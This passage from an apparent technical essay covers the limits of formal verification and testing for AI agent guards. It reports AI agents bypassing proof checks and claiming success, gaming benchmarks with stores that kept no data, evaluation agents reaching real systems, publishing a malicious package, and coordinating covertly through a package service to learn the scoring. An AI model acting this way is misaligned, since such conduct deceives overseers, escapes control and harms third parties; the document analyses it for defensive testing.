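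Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the distributed protocols, although they looked for them specifically. In a sample of 555 reports from a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They caution against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that verification worked where it applied. A bug in verified code can survive only if the specification or the verifier has a flaw that matches the programmer's mistake.

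Three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the search concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so it may have missed problems in other components on which they relied. Still, the bugs found were in components that typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on. The developers could have tested most of the assumptions themselves, and a toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test them detects 13 of the 16 bugs. In the payment guard, the corresponding code is the part that sends orders to the bank and reads the replies.

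### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms both sides' identities, and others had proved the encryption method secure. In 2017, when the handshake was 14 years old, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker could make a device reuse a key unsafely.

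The encryption is safe only if the device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. From the key k and the packet number n, the device computes a stream of bits F(k, n) and combines it with the message m:

c = m ⊕ F(k, n)

The symbol ⊕ means that two bits give 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. If the device encrypts two messages with the same k and n, an eavesdropper can combine the results and the secret stream cancels out:

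c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Anyone who can guess one message can then calculate the other.

A device installs the new key when it receives the third message of the handshake and starts counting packets from the beginning. If its reply gets lost, the access point resends the third message. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and restarted the count, so packet numbers repeated. An attacker could cause this by holding back the reply.

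The attack did not contradict either proof, since the key remained secret and both sides were who they claimed to be. But the model of the handshake did not specify when a device should install the key, and nobody had proved anything about the handshake and the encryption together. The main cause was therefore a model gap. There was also a requirement gap, because users wanted private messages but the handshake theorem guaranteed only that the key stayed secret.

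Comparing the proofs' model with a device that had lost a single message, which happens often on a wireless network, could have revealed the omission. Researchers later modelled both parts together and allowed packet numbers to repeat. This model reproduced the known attacks, and the researchers used it to prove that certain countermeasures prevented them.

### Proofs for code written by AI agents

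Verification has since come to take much less work, which makes the remaining assumptions more important. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote and verified security software at the German company secunet. The agents used SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof. A tool called GNATprove proved all 49,280 required statements, yet the software still contained serious mistakes.

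One was in a program for SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. Both sides must calculate each encryption key from the same ingredients in the same order:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

Here K is a shared secret, H is a fingerprint of the messages exchanged during the set-up, X is a letter that distinguishes one key from another, and ‖ joins the pieces. The agent swapped H and X. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the set-up appeared to work because it did not depend on this calculation, but the first encrypted packet failed. If the program had been tested only against a copy of itself, both sides would have calculated the same wrong key and the test would have passed.

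The other mistake was in a program for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The agent wrote a step that packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The program passed the official tests for that version, and only the tests for the larger versions revealed the error.

GNATprove had shown only that the FrodoKEM and SSH programs were free of certain run-time errors, such as numerical overflow or reading beyond the end of a list. Nobody had formally specified what the two calculations should produce, so no proof could have caught either mistake. Philipp's description of the FrodoKEM case as a correct proof of a wrong specification is therefore inaccurate. Both mistakes are requirement gaps, because the published standards required more than the formal properties covered.

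When the agent could not prove some statements about another encryption program, it inserted a command that makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed. After Philipp prohibited this use of the command, the agent instead excluded code from verification in many places. An automatic ban on such exclusions would not have worked because some code, including the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

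Philipp lists what must be true for the proofs to mean what people take them to mean:

- **The specification matches the standard.** An agent wrote the specification and a human reviewed it.
- **No secrets leak through side channels.** An attacker may learn a key from how long a calculation takes. Tools tested some of the programs for this, but no proof covers it.
- **The code outside SPARK matches its description.** GNATprove checks that the verified code uses the random-number source and the network correctly, but does not examine the code behind them.
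- **The compiler translates correctly.** The proofs concern the source code, whereas the computer runs machine code.
- **The tools and tests are sound.** An agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

Philipp names the first as the largest remaining risk and suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications with the text of their standards. With such a specification for SSH, the proof would have failed because the fields were swapped. Published specifications would help less with a company's payment rules, which usually aren't based on an authoritative technical standard. The paper is one engineer's account of a single project, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are.

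### Anthropic's evaluations and the missing isolation

AI companies test their models' hacking ability by having them attack computers set up for the purpose. No formal proof covered the test environments in the 2026 incidents, so these cases are evidence of false assumptions rather than failed verification. They are still relevant because a guard's guarantee also depends on isolation.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in each of three incidents. The company found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. They involved six runs, four of them from the same test scenario.

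The task was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet.

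Three different models took part, and they interpreted the mismatch differently:

| Model | Runs | What it encountered | How it interpreted this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | In all four runs it eventually recognised the systems as real. In two it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of them. |
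| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The public registry for Python software | It took the registry for part of the simulation and published a malicious package there. |
| An internal research model | 1 | Real servers, which it found after failing to reach its target | It assumed that they were simulated, later concluded that one was real, and stopped. |

Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it.

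The false statement about the internet weakened two protections. The operators relied on it when they ran the models without their usual safeguards against misuse, and the models relied on it when they judged whether an action was harmful. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that the setting was fake, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. When automatic scanners installed the package, it mistook them for scripted parts of the exercise.

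This was mainly a model gap, because the description of the network was wrong. The prompt also had a requirement gap, because it did not say which systems were off limits. No guard checked the models' actions against a policy, so there was no enforcement at that level to fail. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have tested every route to the internet before the evaluations and watched the logs during them. Either company could have discovered the connection by trying to open a public web page from one of the machines.

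An accurate description of the environment would probably not have prevented every failure. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, so a mistaken belief that the network was closed cannot explain that case.

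The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January without Anthropic discovering it until August. According to Anthropic, this incident involved the same evaluation partner and the same kind of misconfiguration as the first three, and the larger scan found no other case of similar severity. Most of what is public about the causes comes from Anthropic. An Irregular spokesperson said in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that Irregular's own investigation was continuing, and Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

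### OpenAI's evaluations and the shared package service

Anthropic had begun its review because of an incident at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given security flaw.

According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in its own isolated environment without direct internet access. Agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service that could get software from outside for them.

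The isolation therefore depended on more than the agents' own connections. Let x → y mean that x can send requests to y. OpenAI had ruled out

agent → internet

but the environment still contained

agent → package service → internet

The second arrangement is safe only if an agent cannot make the service do anything except deliver approved packages. That assumption was false because the service had security flaws, some of them previously unknown.

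OpenAI's network controls refused a direct attempt to reach the internet, as they were written to do. The failure had two causes. The model had a gap, because a check of direct connections missed the indirect route, and the package service's enforcement was faulty. OpenAI's engineers could have traced the indirect route and asked what an agent could reach if the service failed, though they could hardly have known about every flaw in advance.

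OpenAI had also assumed that the agents could not communicate with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, the service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart, and agents could leave messages with just the ordinary permission to install packages. They didn't need a security flaw. OpenAI could have found this model gap by checking whether one test agent could see traces of another's activity.

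By the time of the attack, people at OpenAI had already seen evidence against both assumptions:

- By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet through the package service. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board there and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
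- On 5 July, after the service had broken down, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and restricted how agents could use it.
- On 7 July, the cybersecurity evaluations resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that some of the warnings could have led to an earlier response, and says its incident-response leaders did not realise in early July how significant the message board was. Someone had observed that the isolation was failing, but the people who decided whether to continue did not have all the relevant information. Much of this chronology rests on OpenAI's account, because METR's investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents.

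The evaluation also had a requirement gap. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, but the agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. Many had little chance of succeeding as intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and the ExploitGym paper had warned that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

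OpenAI explains the attack as an attempt to find solutions online. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. This conclusion is tentative because METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis of over a thousand long transcripts.

If METR is right, the attackers also made a false assumption. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to produce the secret flags without solving the tasks. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags, so they did not simply submit them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

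## Why an agent's search finds errors in a specification

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and each could try many actions. A specification that has caused no trouble in years of ordinary use can fail under that much searching. An agent that compares thousands of possible actions may find one that the specification misdescribes, and may prefer it because it is misdescribed.

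### The arithmetic of search

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the actions an agent might propose is harmful but passes the guard because of a mismatch between the specification and reality. An employee who took one action a day, without looking for the mismatch, would on average need 27 years to hit on it. An agent can instead draw up n candidates, drop those that break the policy and run the one that scores best on its task. If each candidate exploits the mismatch with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does so is

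1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/10,000 this gives:

| Candidates | Chance that at least one exploits the mismatch |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

An action that the specification misdescribes causes harm only if the agent picks it. The agent will pick it if it also scores best, which is likely when the mismatch lets the agent skip something slow or expensive. If misdescribed actions always score best and the agent considers 10,000 candidates per task, an error that affects one action in 10,000 would spoil 63 per cent of tasks. A mismatch that doesn't affect the score is no more common among the chosen actions than among the candidates.

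The formula also assumes that the candidates are independent and that p is the same for every task. Neither assumption is quite true, since candidates from one model tend to resemble each other. Suppose the mismatch can arise in only one task in ten, and affects 1 in 1,000 candidates there. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000. But a search over 10,000 candidates will almost always find the mismatch in the tasks where it can arise and never in the others, so it finds it in about 10 per cent of all tasks instead of 63 per cent.

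Much depends on when the search stops. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that kept writing programs until one passed a set of tests. If an attempt is correct with probability q, and wrong but accepted with probability f, the first accepted program is wrong with probability

f / (f + q)

More attempts don't change the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is f/(f + q), where f is the chance that an attempt produces a wrong program that is accepted and q is the chance that it produces a correct one. With f = 1/10,000 and q = 1/2, about 1 accepted program in 5,000 is wrong. If correct programs are as rare as wrongly accepted ones, half are wrong. If the task is impossible, as some of the ExploitGym tasks may have been, all of them are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that the tasks that needed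 many attempts were also the most prone to false acceptance. When they included a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, but the formula applies to any model.

Feedback can make a search much faster. Suppose an exploit needs four particular choices, and a random candidate makes each with probability 1/10. Only 1 candidate in 10,000 makes all four, so a blind search needs 10,000 attempts on average. If each correct choice raises the score a little and the agent keeps it, the agent needs about 10 attempts per choice, or 40 in all. This works only if the score reflects partial progress. Krentsel and colleagues point out that an agent can learn more about what its evaluator rewards from error messages, benchmark scores and review comments. A guard that explains its refusals helps the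 agent in the same way, although an honest agent needs the explanation to correct its request.

An operator can sometimes prevent an agent from gaining anything by repeated attempts. In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract, a hotel must have a rating of at least 7 from a fixed AI model. The travel agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel, receives a rating of 5 and requests another rating. The Airlock returns the recorded 5. If it had run the model again for each request, and the model wrongly approved the hotel in 5 per cent of cases, the agent would have had a 64 per cent chance of at least one approval in 20 requests.

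### A database that did not store its data

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that found such an error. Its system, Jitskit, has AI agents write key-value stores, which are databases that look up each value by its key. Jitskit gives the agents a description of the hardware, the expected workload and the required properties. The agents write a store, a test suite checks that it works correctly, and a benchmark measures its throughput in operations per second. The agents then revise the store and repeat the process, for up to 50 rounds in the main experiments. The test suite corresponds to the guard, and the candidates are whole programs instead of tool calls.

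In one early run, about 12 rounds brought no progress, and then throughput rose roughly sixfold. The new store passed the correctness checks. A human reviewer was surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers read requests. The benchmark calculated each test value v from the key k and a small seed s:

v = g(k, s)

The store kept only the 16-byte seed for each key. When the benchmark read a value, the store recomputed g(k, s) and returned the right bytes. In the study's later experiments, a typical workload had 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, while the seeds for that many keys would take 4 GB. Keeping only seeds therefore let the whole workload fit in memory, without slow disk reads. But a customer's data does not come from g, so the store could not have returned it.

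Krentsel and colleagues attribute this failure to both gaps. The requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, which is a requirement gap. The benchmark used predictable values although real ones are arbitrary, which is a model gap. Fixing one gap would not fix the other. A formal proof would not have exposed the problem either, because someone could have proved that the store returns the last value written for every value the benchmark can produce.

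The division between these gaps is less clear than Liu and colleagues suggest, because it depends on what people had written down and what they had only assumed. Their sample requirements already ask that a read return the last value written. If the store in question had the same requirements, those requirements ruled out the shortcut for any value that g did not generate, and the model gap alone explains the failure. If the environment model did allow arbitrary values and only the tests were too narrow, the mistake was an evaluation gap, which a proof would have closed.

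Liu and colleagues list nine such shortcuts from four series of runs. One store replaced the database with a table of one bit per key and returned made-up values on reads, which raised throughput about 37-fold. The programming agent Claude Code took shortcuts in at least four of 18 configurations when the team ran it without Jitskit's planning and checking.

### Optimisation without deceit

The agent's task was to raise throughput, and the seed trick did that, so there is no need to assume the agent meant to cheat. Krentsel and colleagues compare this to a cleaning robot that earns points for the dust it collects and so tips dirt onto the floor to sweep it up again. They think human developers are less likely to do such things because developers know what a database is for, even if it isn't in the requirements.

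Economists and AI researchers know the general problem as Goodhart's law: once people use a measure to choose between options, it becomes a worse guide to what they really want. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several mechanisms behind it. They write G for the goal and M for the measure that stands in for it. In the simplest case, which they call regressional,

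M = G + noise

Selecting for a high M also selects for favourable noise. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, noise accounts on average for half of a high score's excess over the mean. The chosen option is still better than average, but not as good as its score suggests.

The extremal case is more dangerous. The measure follows the goal over the usual range, but the relation changes beyond some point. The database is an example. Among stores that really hold their data, faster is better, but memory and disks limit how fast such a store can be. A score beyond that limit is a sign that the store no longer holds its data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that typical outputs avoid this problem, but optimising too hard leads away from them.

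An agent's search affects a guard's policy in a similar way, even though the policy only permits or forbids actions and gives no score. For example, the payment guard with a 1,000-euro limit ignores a 3 per cent bank fee. If the agent pays invoices as they arrive and they come to 600 euros, the bank takes 618 and nobody is harmed. If the manager instead asks the agent to pay off as much debt as the limit allows, the agent looks for invoices that add up to exactly 1,000 euros, and the bank takes 1,030. The guard omits the fee in both cases, but only the second task gives the agent a reason to spend right up to the limit. Ciliberto and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant for the point that an agent optimising within the rules pushes towards cases where the rules and the intended protection differ.

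The damage this does depends on the size of rare errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal, that is, on how likely very large discrepancies are. Long tails make Goodhart's law more likely to hold. Errors in a specification may well have such a tail, because most actions never touch them and a few score much higher through them.

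### An attacker who picks the action

An attacker who plants instructions in an email or a web page need not rely on chance. They may spend weeks searching for a weakness with their own copy of the agent, then send a single message that requests the harmful action. The figure of 1 in 10,000 no longer matters, because the attacker chooses when the request arrives. Manheim and Garrabrant call the corresponding mechanism adversarial, in which someone with other goals knows which measure the operator uses and acts on that knowledge.

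The rarity of a failure gives little protection. One of Jitskit's stores, for example, drops a write without warning if it has to look through more than 64 slots for a free one. According to a comment in its code, this "should be extremely rare". That may be true of ordinary keys, but an attacker who could choose the keys might be able to make it happen at will.

A guard can stop a hijacked agent without detecting the attack. In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel example, a forged message from a visa office tells the agent to send a client's passport to a new address. The guard, called the Airlock, blocks this because the consulate is the only approved recipient in the contract. But if the approved addresses included a former consulate address that the attacker had since acquired, the Airlock would let the passport through.

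The agent can also act as an adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that optimise a learned score, states that its results probably did not capture such behaviour because its models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and it advises caution in extending those results to stronger models. The agents that studied OpenAI's scoring program in July 2026 were far more capable than the models in that study.

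### Invented facts

An agent can also cause harm by hallucinating, which Krentsel and colleagues define as acting on an invented requirement or an invented fact about the environment. For example, an agent might silently discard repeated refund requests to follow a company rule that doesn't exist, or write a program that calls a nonexistent compression service.

An agent can invent something, such as a service that doesn't exist, without being rewarded for it, so these inventions don't become more common merely because the agent optimises harder. A check against the real system often exposes the error immediately, because a call to a missing service fails. The danger is greater if the check relies on the same false assumption, for example because the same agent wrote a simulated version of the service for its tests.

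A guard does not depend on the agent's beliefs, so if the payment agent hallucinates a budget of 5,000 euros, the guard still stops it at 1,000. But the guard cannot stop a hallucination from causing an action that the policy allows, such as paying a genuine supplier for an order that nobody placed. If an AI model drafts the rules or the environment model, the specification can also contain hallucinated facts, which the guard then enforces.

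Programming agents routinely ask for software packages that don't exist, and Krentsel and colleagues note that attackers exploit this by registering the invented names in advance. The next time an agent requests one of these packages, it installs the attacker's code. A policy that permits any package from the public registry would allow the installation.

### Would more AI reviewers help?

If agents can search so quickly, an operator might use other agents to check their work. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose each of ten reviewers misses an ordinary error half the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten miss it in only 1 case in 1,024. But suppose one error in ten comes from something missing in the specification, and the reviewers have only the specification to check against. They will all miss that error, so adding reviewers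 reduces the share of undetected errors towards 10 per cent but never below it. Krentsel and colleagues make this argument without the numbers. They point out that reviewers who work from the same requirements, environment model and tests judge a program against the same premises.

Reviewers can also all miss the same error even when the specification is complete. In one Jitskit store, a read that overlapped with a write could return a mixture of the old and new values. The printed requirements forbid this, yet ten passes of AI code review missed it. A test that placed the key inside each stored value revealed 3 wrong results in 675 million reads.

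AI reviewers can find problems that the specification doesn't mention, because they also know a good deal about databases in general. Jitskit includes an auditor, an AI agent that reads the code every few rounds and looks for behaviour that passes the tests but defeats their purpose. It found that one store used each key directly as a position in memory, which worked only because the test keys were consecutive whole numbers. The auditor added a test with scrambled keys, and the shortcut failed. A design without the shortcut had 17 per cent lower throughput. General knowledge helps less with one company's private rules, such as a manager's unwritten wish that nobody pay for chairs before they arrive.

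Reviewers do better with evidence that does not come from the specification. *AIChilles* (2026) presents a tool that compares an AI-improved program with the human-written program it replaced, searching for valid workloads on which the new one does worse. The tool found hidden weaknesses in several applications. The older program is useful because it contains precautions that its developers never listed as requirements, though the comparison can't reveal a fault that both programs share. For the payment agent, a reviewer with the bank statement could find the missing fee, but reviewers with only the formula and the line spent′ = spent + amount would have no reason to suspect it, however many there were.

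## Testing a specification against the real system

A specification's policy and its environment model need different tests. An operator tests the policy by asking the people responsible for it to judge particular requests, and tests the environment model by measuring what the tools and surrounding systems do. For example, a bank statement can show that the model omits a fee, but not whether the manager wanted the agent to pay reminders.

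### Requests at the edge of a rule

A boundary case is a request at or just beside a line that the policy draws. Suppose the shop allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery, or later with a manager's approval:

today − delivered(o) ≤ 30 or approved_order(o)

The obvious boundary cases are orders that arrived 30 and 31 days ago. Others come from asking what each term means in unusual circumstances. A neighbour may have accepted the parcel five days before the customer collected it, or the order may have come in two parcels three weeks apart. The person responsible for refunds decides whether the agent should pay in each case, and the operator compares her decisions with the guard's output.

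Krentsel and colleagues recommend collecting such cases before deployment. They also suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them the computer's, because people often rely too much on automated advice. If the manager disagrees with the guard, either the formula is wrong or she wants something nobody has written down. If two managers disagree, the shop has no settled rule yet, and rewriting the formula won't help.

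New kinds of request also appear after deployment. Krentsel and colleagues argue that an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below 100 dollars should pass its first four-figure refund to a person, because the earlier judgements give no clear guidance on it.

### Deliberate mistakes in the policy

Once the manager has judged some cases, the operator can rerun them automatically whenever the policy changes. Mutation testing checks whether these tests would detect a mistake in the policy. A program makes one small change to the policy, producing a "mutant", and reruns the tests. The mutant is "killed" if at least one result changes. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

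Suppose the shop has three tests. The guard should allow a refund 10 days after delivery, block one after 60 days, and allow one after 60 days if a manager approved it. Here are four mutants of the refund rule:

| Change to the rule | Do the three tests notice? | Test that would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "or approved_order(o)" | Yes | |
| Replace "or" with "and" | Yes | |
| Replace 30 with 40 | No | Delivered 31 days ago, no approval |
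| Accept approval of any order by the same customer | No | Delivered 60 days ago, approval for a different order |

The score is 2 out of 4, and the two survivors show which tests to add. Some survivors are harmless. For example, if all amounts are whole euros, changing "≤ 1000" to "< 1001" has no effect, so no test can detect it. A person has to identify such cases.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied the technique to ten multi-agent systems. In one, an airline's first agent passes each customer to either an agent that answers questions or an agent that changes seats. A restriction prevents the question-answering agent from using the seat-changing tool. If someone deletes the restriction, customers still get their answers, so a test that only checks whether the agents complete their tasks is likely to miss the change.

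Kahani and Bagherzadeh created 1,084 mutants and ran each test three times, because language models' responses can vary. They compared three test suites that imitate common practice: a developer's quick checks, random tests and tests of task success. The best suite scored 0.717 when any change in the agents' tool use or handovers counted as detection, but only 0.559 when detection required a forbidden tool call. Removed restrictions were the hardest to detect, with scores between 0.19 and 0.28.

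A fourth suite, which tests every agent, permission, restriction and handover, scored 1.000. Kahani and Bagherzadeh use it only as a reference point because it covers the elements that most of the mutants alter. They state that removing a restriction didn't make the tool available, because the mutant added no permission to use it. The low scores for these mutants therefore show that tests can miss the loss of a safeguard, not that harmful calls went through. An operator can avoid this problem by requesting each forbidden action in a test and checking that the system refuses it.

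The overall pass rate is a poor way to detect such changes. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) uses mutants of an airline agent's instructions, one of which lacks the rule on cancelling within 24 hours. If b tests involve the altered rule and passed before the change, the pass rate over N tests can fall because of it by at most

b / N

With 2 such tests among 50, the fall is at most 4 percentage points, which random variation between runs can easily hide. Comparing results test by test avoids this problem.

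A checker can also reject a mutant for the wrong reason. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) pairs each mutant with a minimal example that exposes it and the expected reason for rejection. It excludes mutants that only damage an outer checksum, because a checker can reject those without evaluating the rule being tested. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) mutates the checker's own code at the points where it rejects input.

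A high mutation score is evidence about the tests, not the policy. If nobody thought to test an excessive amount, the shop's tests could kill every mutant while the guard still allowed an 800-euro refund for a 40-euro kettle.

### Rules that never apply

A rule of the form "if A, then B" is vacuously true when A is never true. The condition on an empty list of tool calls, which Moon and Varshney discovered in one of their proofs, had this fault. For a simpler example, suppose the shop learns about the kettle and adds a rule for large refunds:

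if currency = "EURO" and amount > 500, then approved_order(o)

The shop's order system writes "EUR". The first condition is therefore always false, the rule blocks nothing, and the kettle refund still passes.

One vacuity check replaces B with a statement that is always false. The rule should then block every refund over 500 euros, even those that a manager approved, so a test that expects the guard to allow an approved refund of 800 euros should fail. If the test still passes, the rule never applied to that refund. A solver can look for the same problem without tests by searching for an order that makes A true. If the environment model lists the currency codes that the order system really uses, the solver will prove that no such order exists. But if the model allows any text as a currency, the solver will return an order in "EURO" and the rule will look effective.

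The operator can also replay last month's requests and count how often each rule's condition was true. A count of zero doesn't prove that a rule is faulty, since a rule against a rare disaster should seldom apply. If the count is zero, someone should try to trigger the rule with a request that passes through the real order system, because a tester who types the request by hand may write "EURO" too.

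### Comparing predictions with measurements

A conformance test checks whether the real system behaves as the environment model predicts. In the notation of the theorem on world safety, D(s, s′) means that the model lists s′ as a possible outcome of a call in state s, and ρ(w, s) means that the record s validly describes the world w. The test runs as follows:

1. Choose a state s and a call that the guard would allow in that state.
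2. Compute the permitted results from the model, {s′ : D(s, s′)}.
3. Bring a realistic copy of the system into state s and run the call.
4. Read the guard's new record, and measure the world by a route that doesn't pass through the guard or the tool.
5. Check that the new record is one of the permitted results, which tests coverage. Then check that it validly describes the measured world, which tests fidelity.
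6. If either check fails, save the state, the call and the measurements, and find out whether the model, the tool or the measurement is wrong. Otherwise choose another state and call.

For the payment agent, the independent route in step 4 is the bank statement. Suppose the model still has the line spent′ = spent + amount, and the tester makes three payments:

| Payment | "Spent" in the guard's record | Total charged by the bank | Excess |
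|---|---|---|---|
| 100.00 | 100.00 | 103.00 | 3.00 |
| 40.00 | 140.00 | 144.20 | 4.20 |
| 250.00 | 390.00 | 401.70 | 11.70 |

As in the earlier fee example, the coverage check passes and the fidelity check fails at the first payment. That payment alone doesn't reveal the cause, because a flat fee of 3 euros would have had the same effect. The second payment rules out a flat fee, which would have brought the total to 146 euros. The tester should therefore vary the amount, country, currency and anything else that might affect the fee.

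Accountants call such a comparison reconciliation, and an operator can continue it after the agent starts work. It should match each order to a charge and each charge to an order. An order without a charge may be pending, but a charge without an order means money left the account by a route outside the guard, such as the accountant's browser. Comparing only the totals can hide errors. For example, a supplier's refund of 11.70 euros would make the totals in the table agree.

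The copy in step 3 can contain the same mistake as the model. A bank's test environment may be meant only for trying out message formats, and may charge no fees. The three payments would then show no excess, so the tester also has to make a few small payments from a real account. Krentsel and colleagues propose starting with tests that need few resources, to eliminate bad candidates early, and moving on to more realistic ones. Testers also need to calibrate each stage against the next to learn how well its results predict the more realistic ones.

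*AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a method for testing AI agents, recommends metamorphic tests when nobody knows the right result in advance. These tests check a relation between two runs instead of the result of one. For example, paying 100 euros at once should cost as much as paying 50 euros twice. A flat fee of 3 euros breaks this relation, because the single payment costs 103 euros and the two payments cost 106. A fee of 3 per cent doesn't break it, so this test would miss the payment agent's error.

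### Faults, closed networks and updates

Tests of unusual situations are more likely to find errors in an environment model, because its author probably had ordinary ones in mind. Fault injection creates unusual situations deliberately. For example, a tester can cut the connection after the bank has received an order for 100 euros but before the guard gets the reply. If the guard treats the order as failed and sends a new one without recording a second payment, the bank takes 206 euros, including a 3-euro fee for each order. The guard's record shows only 103 euros, even if it includes the fee.

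Kahani and Bagherzadeh included two such faults among their mutants, a tool that returns an error and one that returns a malformed answer. Neither fault changes the written description of the agents and their permissions, so a reviewer can't detect it by comparing descriptions, and the tester has to run the system.

In the environment model for an isolated agent, certain connections don't exist. In response to the evaluation incidents of July 2026, Krentsel and colleagues recommend that operators treat isolation as an assumption and verify it before an evaluation starts. The network should also block all outgoing connections except those expressly allowed.

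A program running in the agent's place, with the agent's permissions, can test the assumption by trying to reach outside addresses. It should do this both directly and through every service the agent can use, such as the package service at OpenAI. It can also leave a marker in that service from one agent's environment and check whether the marker is visible from another's.

A failed connection doesn't prove that the network is closed, because the address may contain a typo. To check, the tester should run the same program on a computer with internet access, where it should succeed. A missing reply is also weak evidence, because the network may let requests out and block only the replies, which would still allow an agent to leak a password. The tester can detect this by sending the requests to a server they control and reading its log.

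All these results describe the system on the day of the test. The operator should repeat the tests after every update to the guard, the tools or the network, and also on a regular schedule, because a bank can raise its fee without any change to the operator's software.

### How AWS compares Cedar with its formal model

The guard's own code also has to match a formal description. AWS's proofs about Cedar concern a model of about 1,700 lines in Lean, but its customers use a faster implementation of about 15,700 lines in Rust. *How We Built Cedar* explains how AWS uses differential testing to check that the two agree. A program generates a policy, some data and a request, gives them to both versions and reports any difference in the output. A decision takes only a few microseconds, and AWS runs each kind of test for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs.

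By 2024, this comparison had found 10 bugs. Another 11 came from testing general properties of the Rust code, such as whether printing a policy as text and reading it back returns the same policy. Trying to prove properties of the Lean model revealed four more.

Some of the mistakes were in the Lean model, which wrongly rejected "::", a valid abbreviation in internet addresses. In an early version, the Lean model and the Rust code gave different lengths for the same text because one counted bytes and the other counted visible characters. AWS eventually removed the length feature after deciding that it confused users more than it helped them.

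If a program generates policies, data and requests independently, most policies refer to things that don't exist, and the test mainly exercises error handling. AWS therefore generates a schema first, then data that fit it, then policies and requests about those data. Even so, 35.5 per cent of the generated conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false", so they tested very little. An additional generator reduced this share to 9.7 per cent.

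*How We Built Cedar* also lists nine bugs that the tests missed. One made the program that checks policies run forever on certain inputs, which random generation was very unlikely to produce. AWS found this bug while trying to prove that the program always stops. The tests also missed crashes caused by malformed policies, because the generator produced only well-formed ones.

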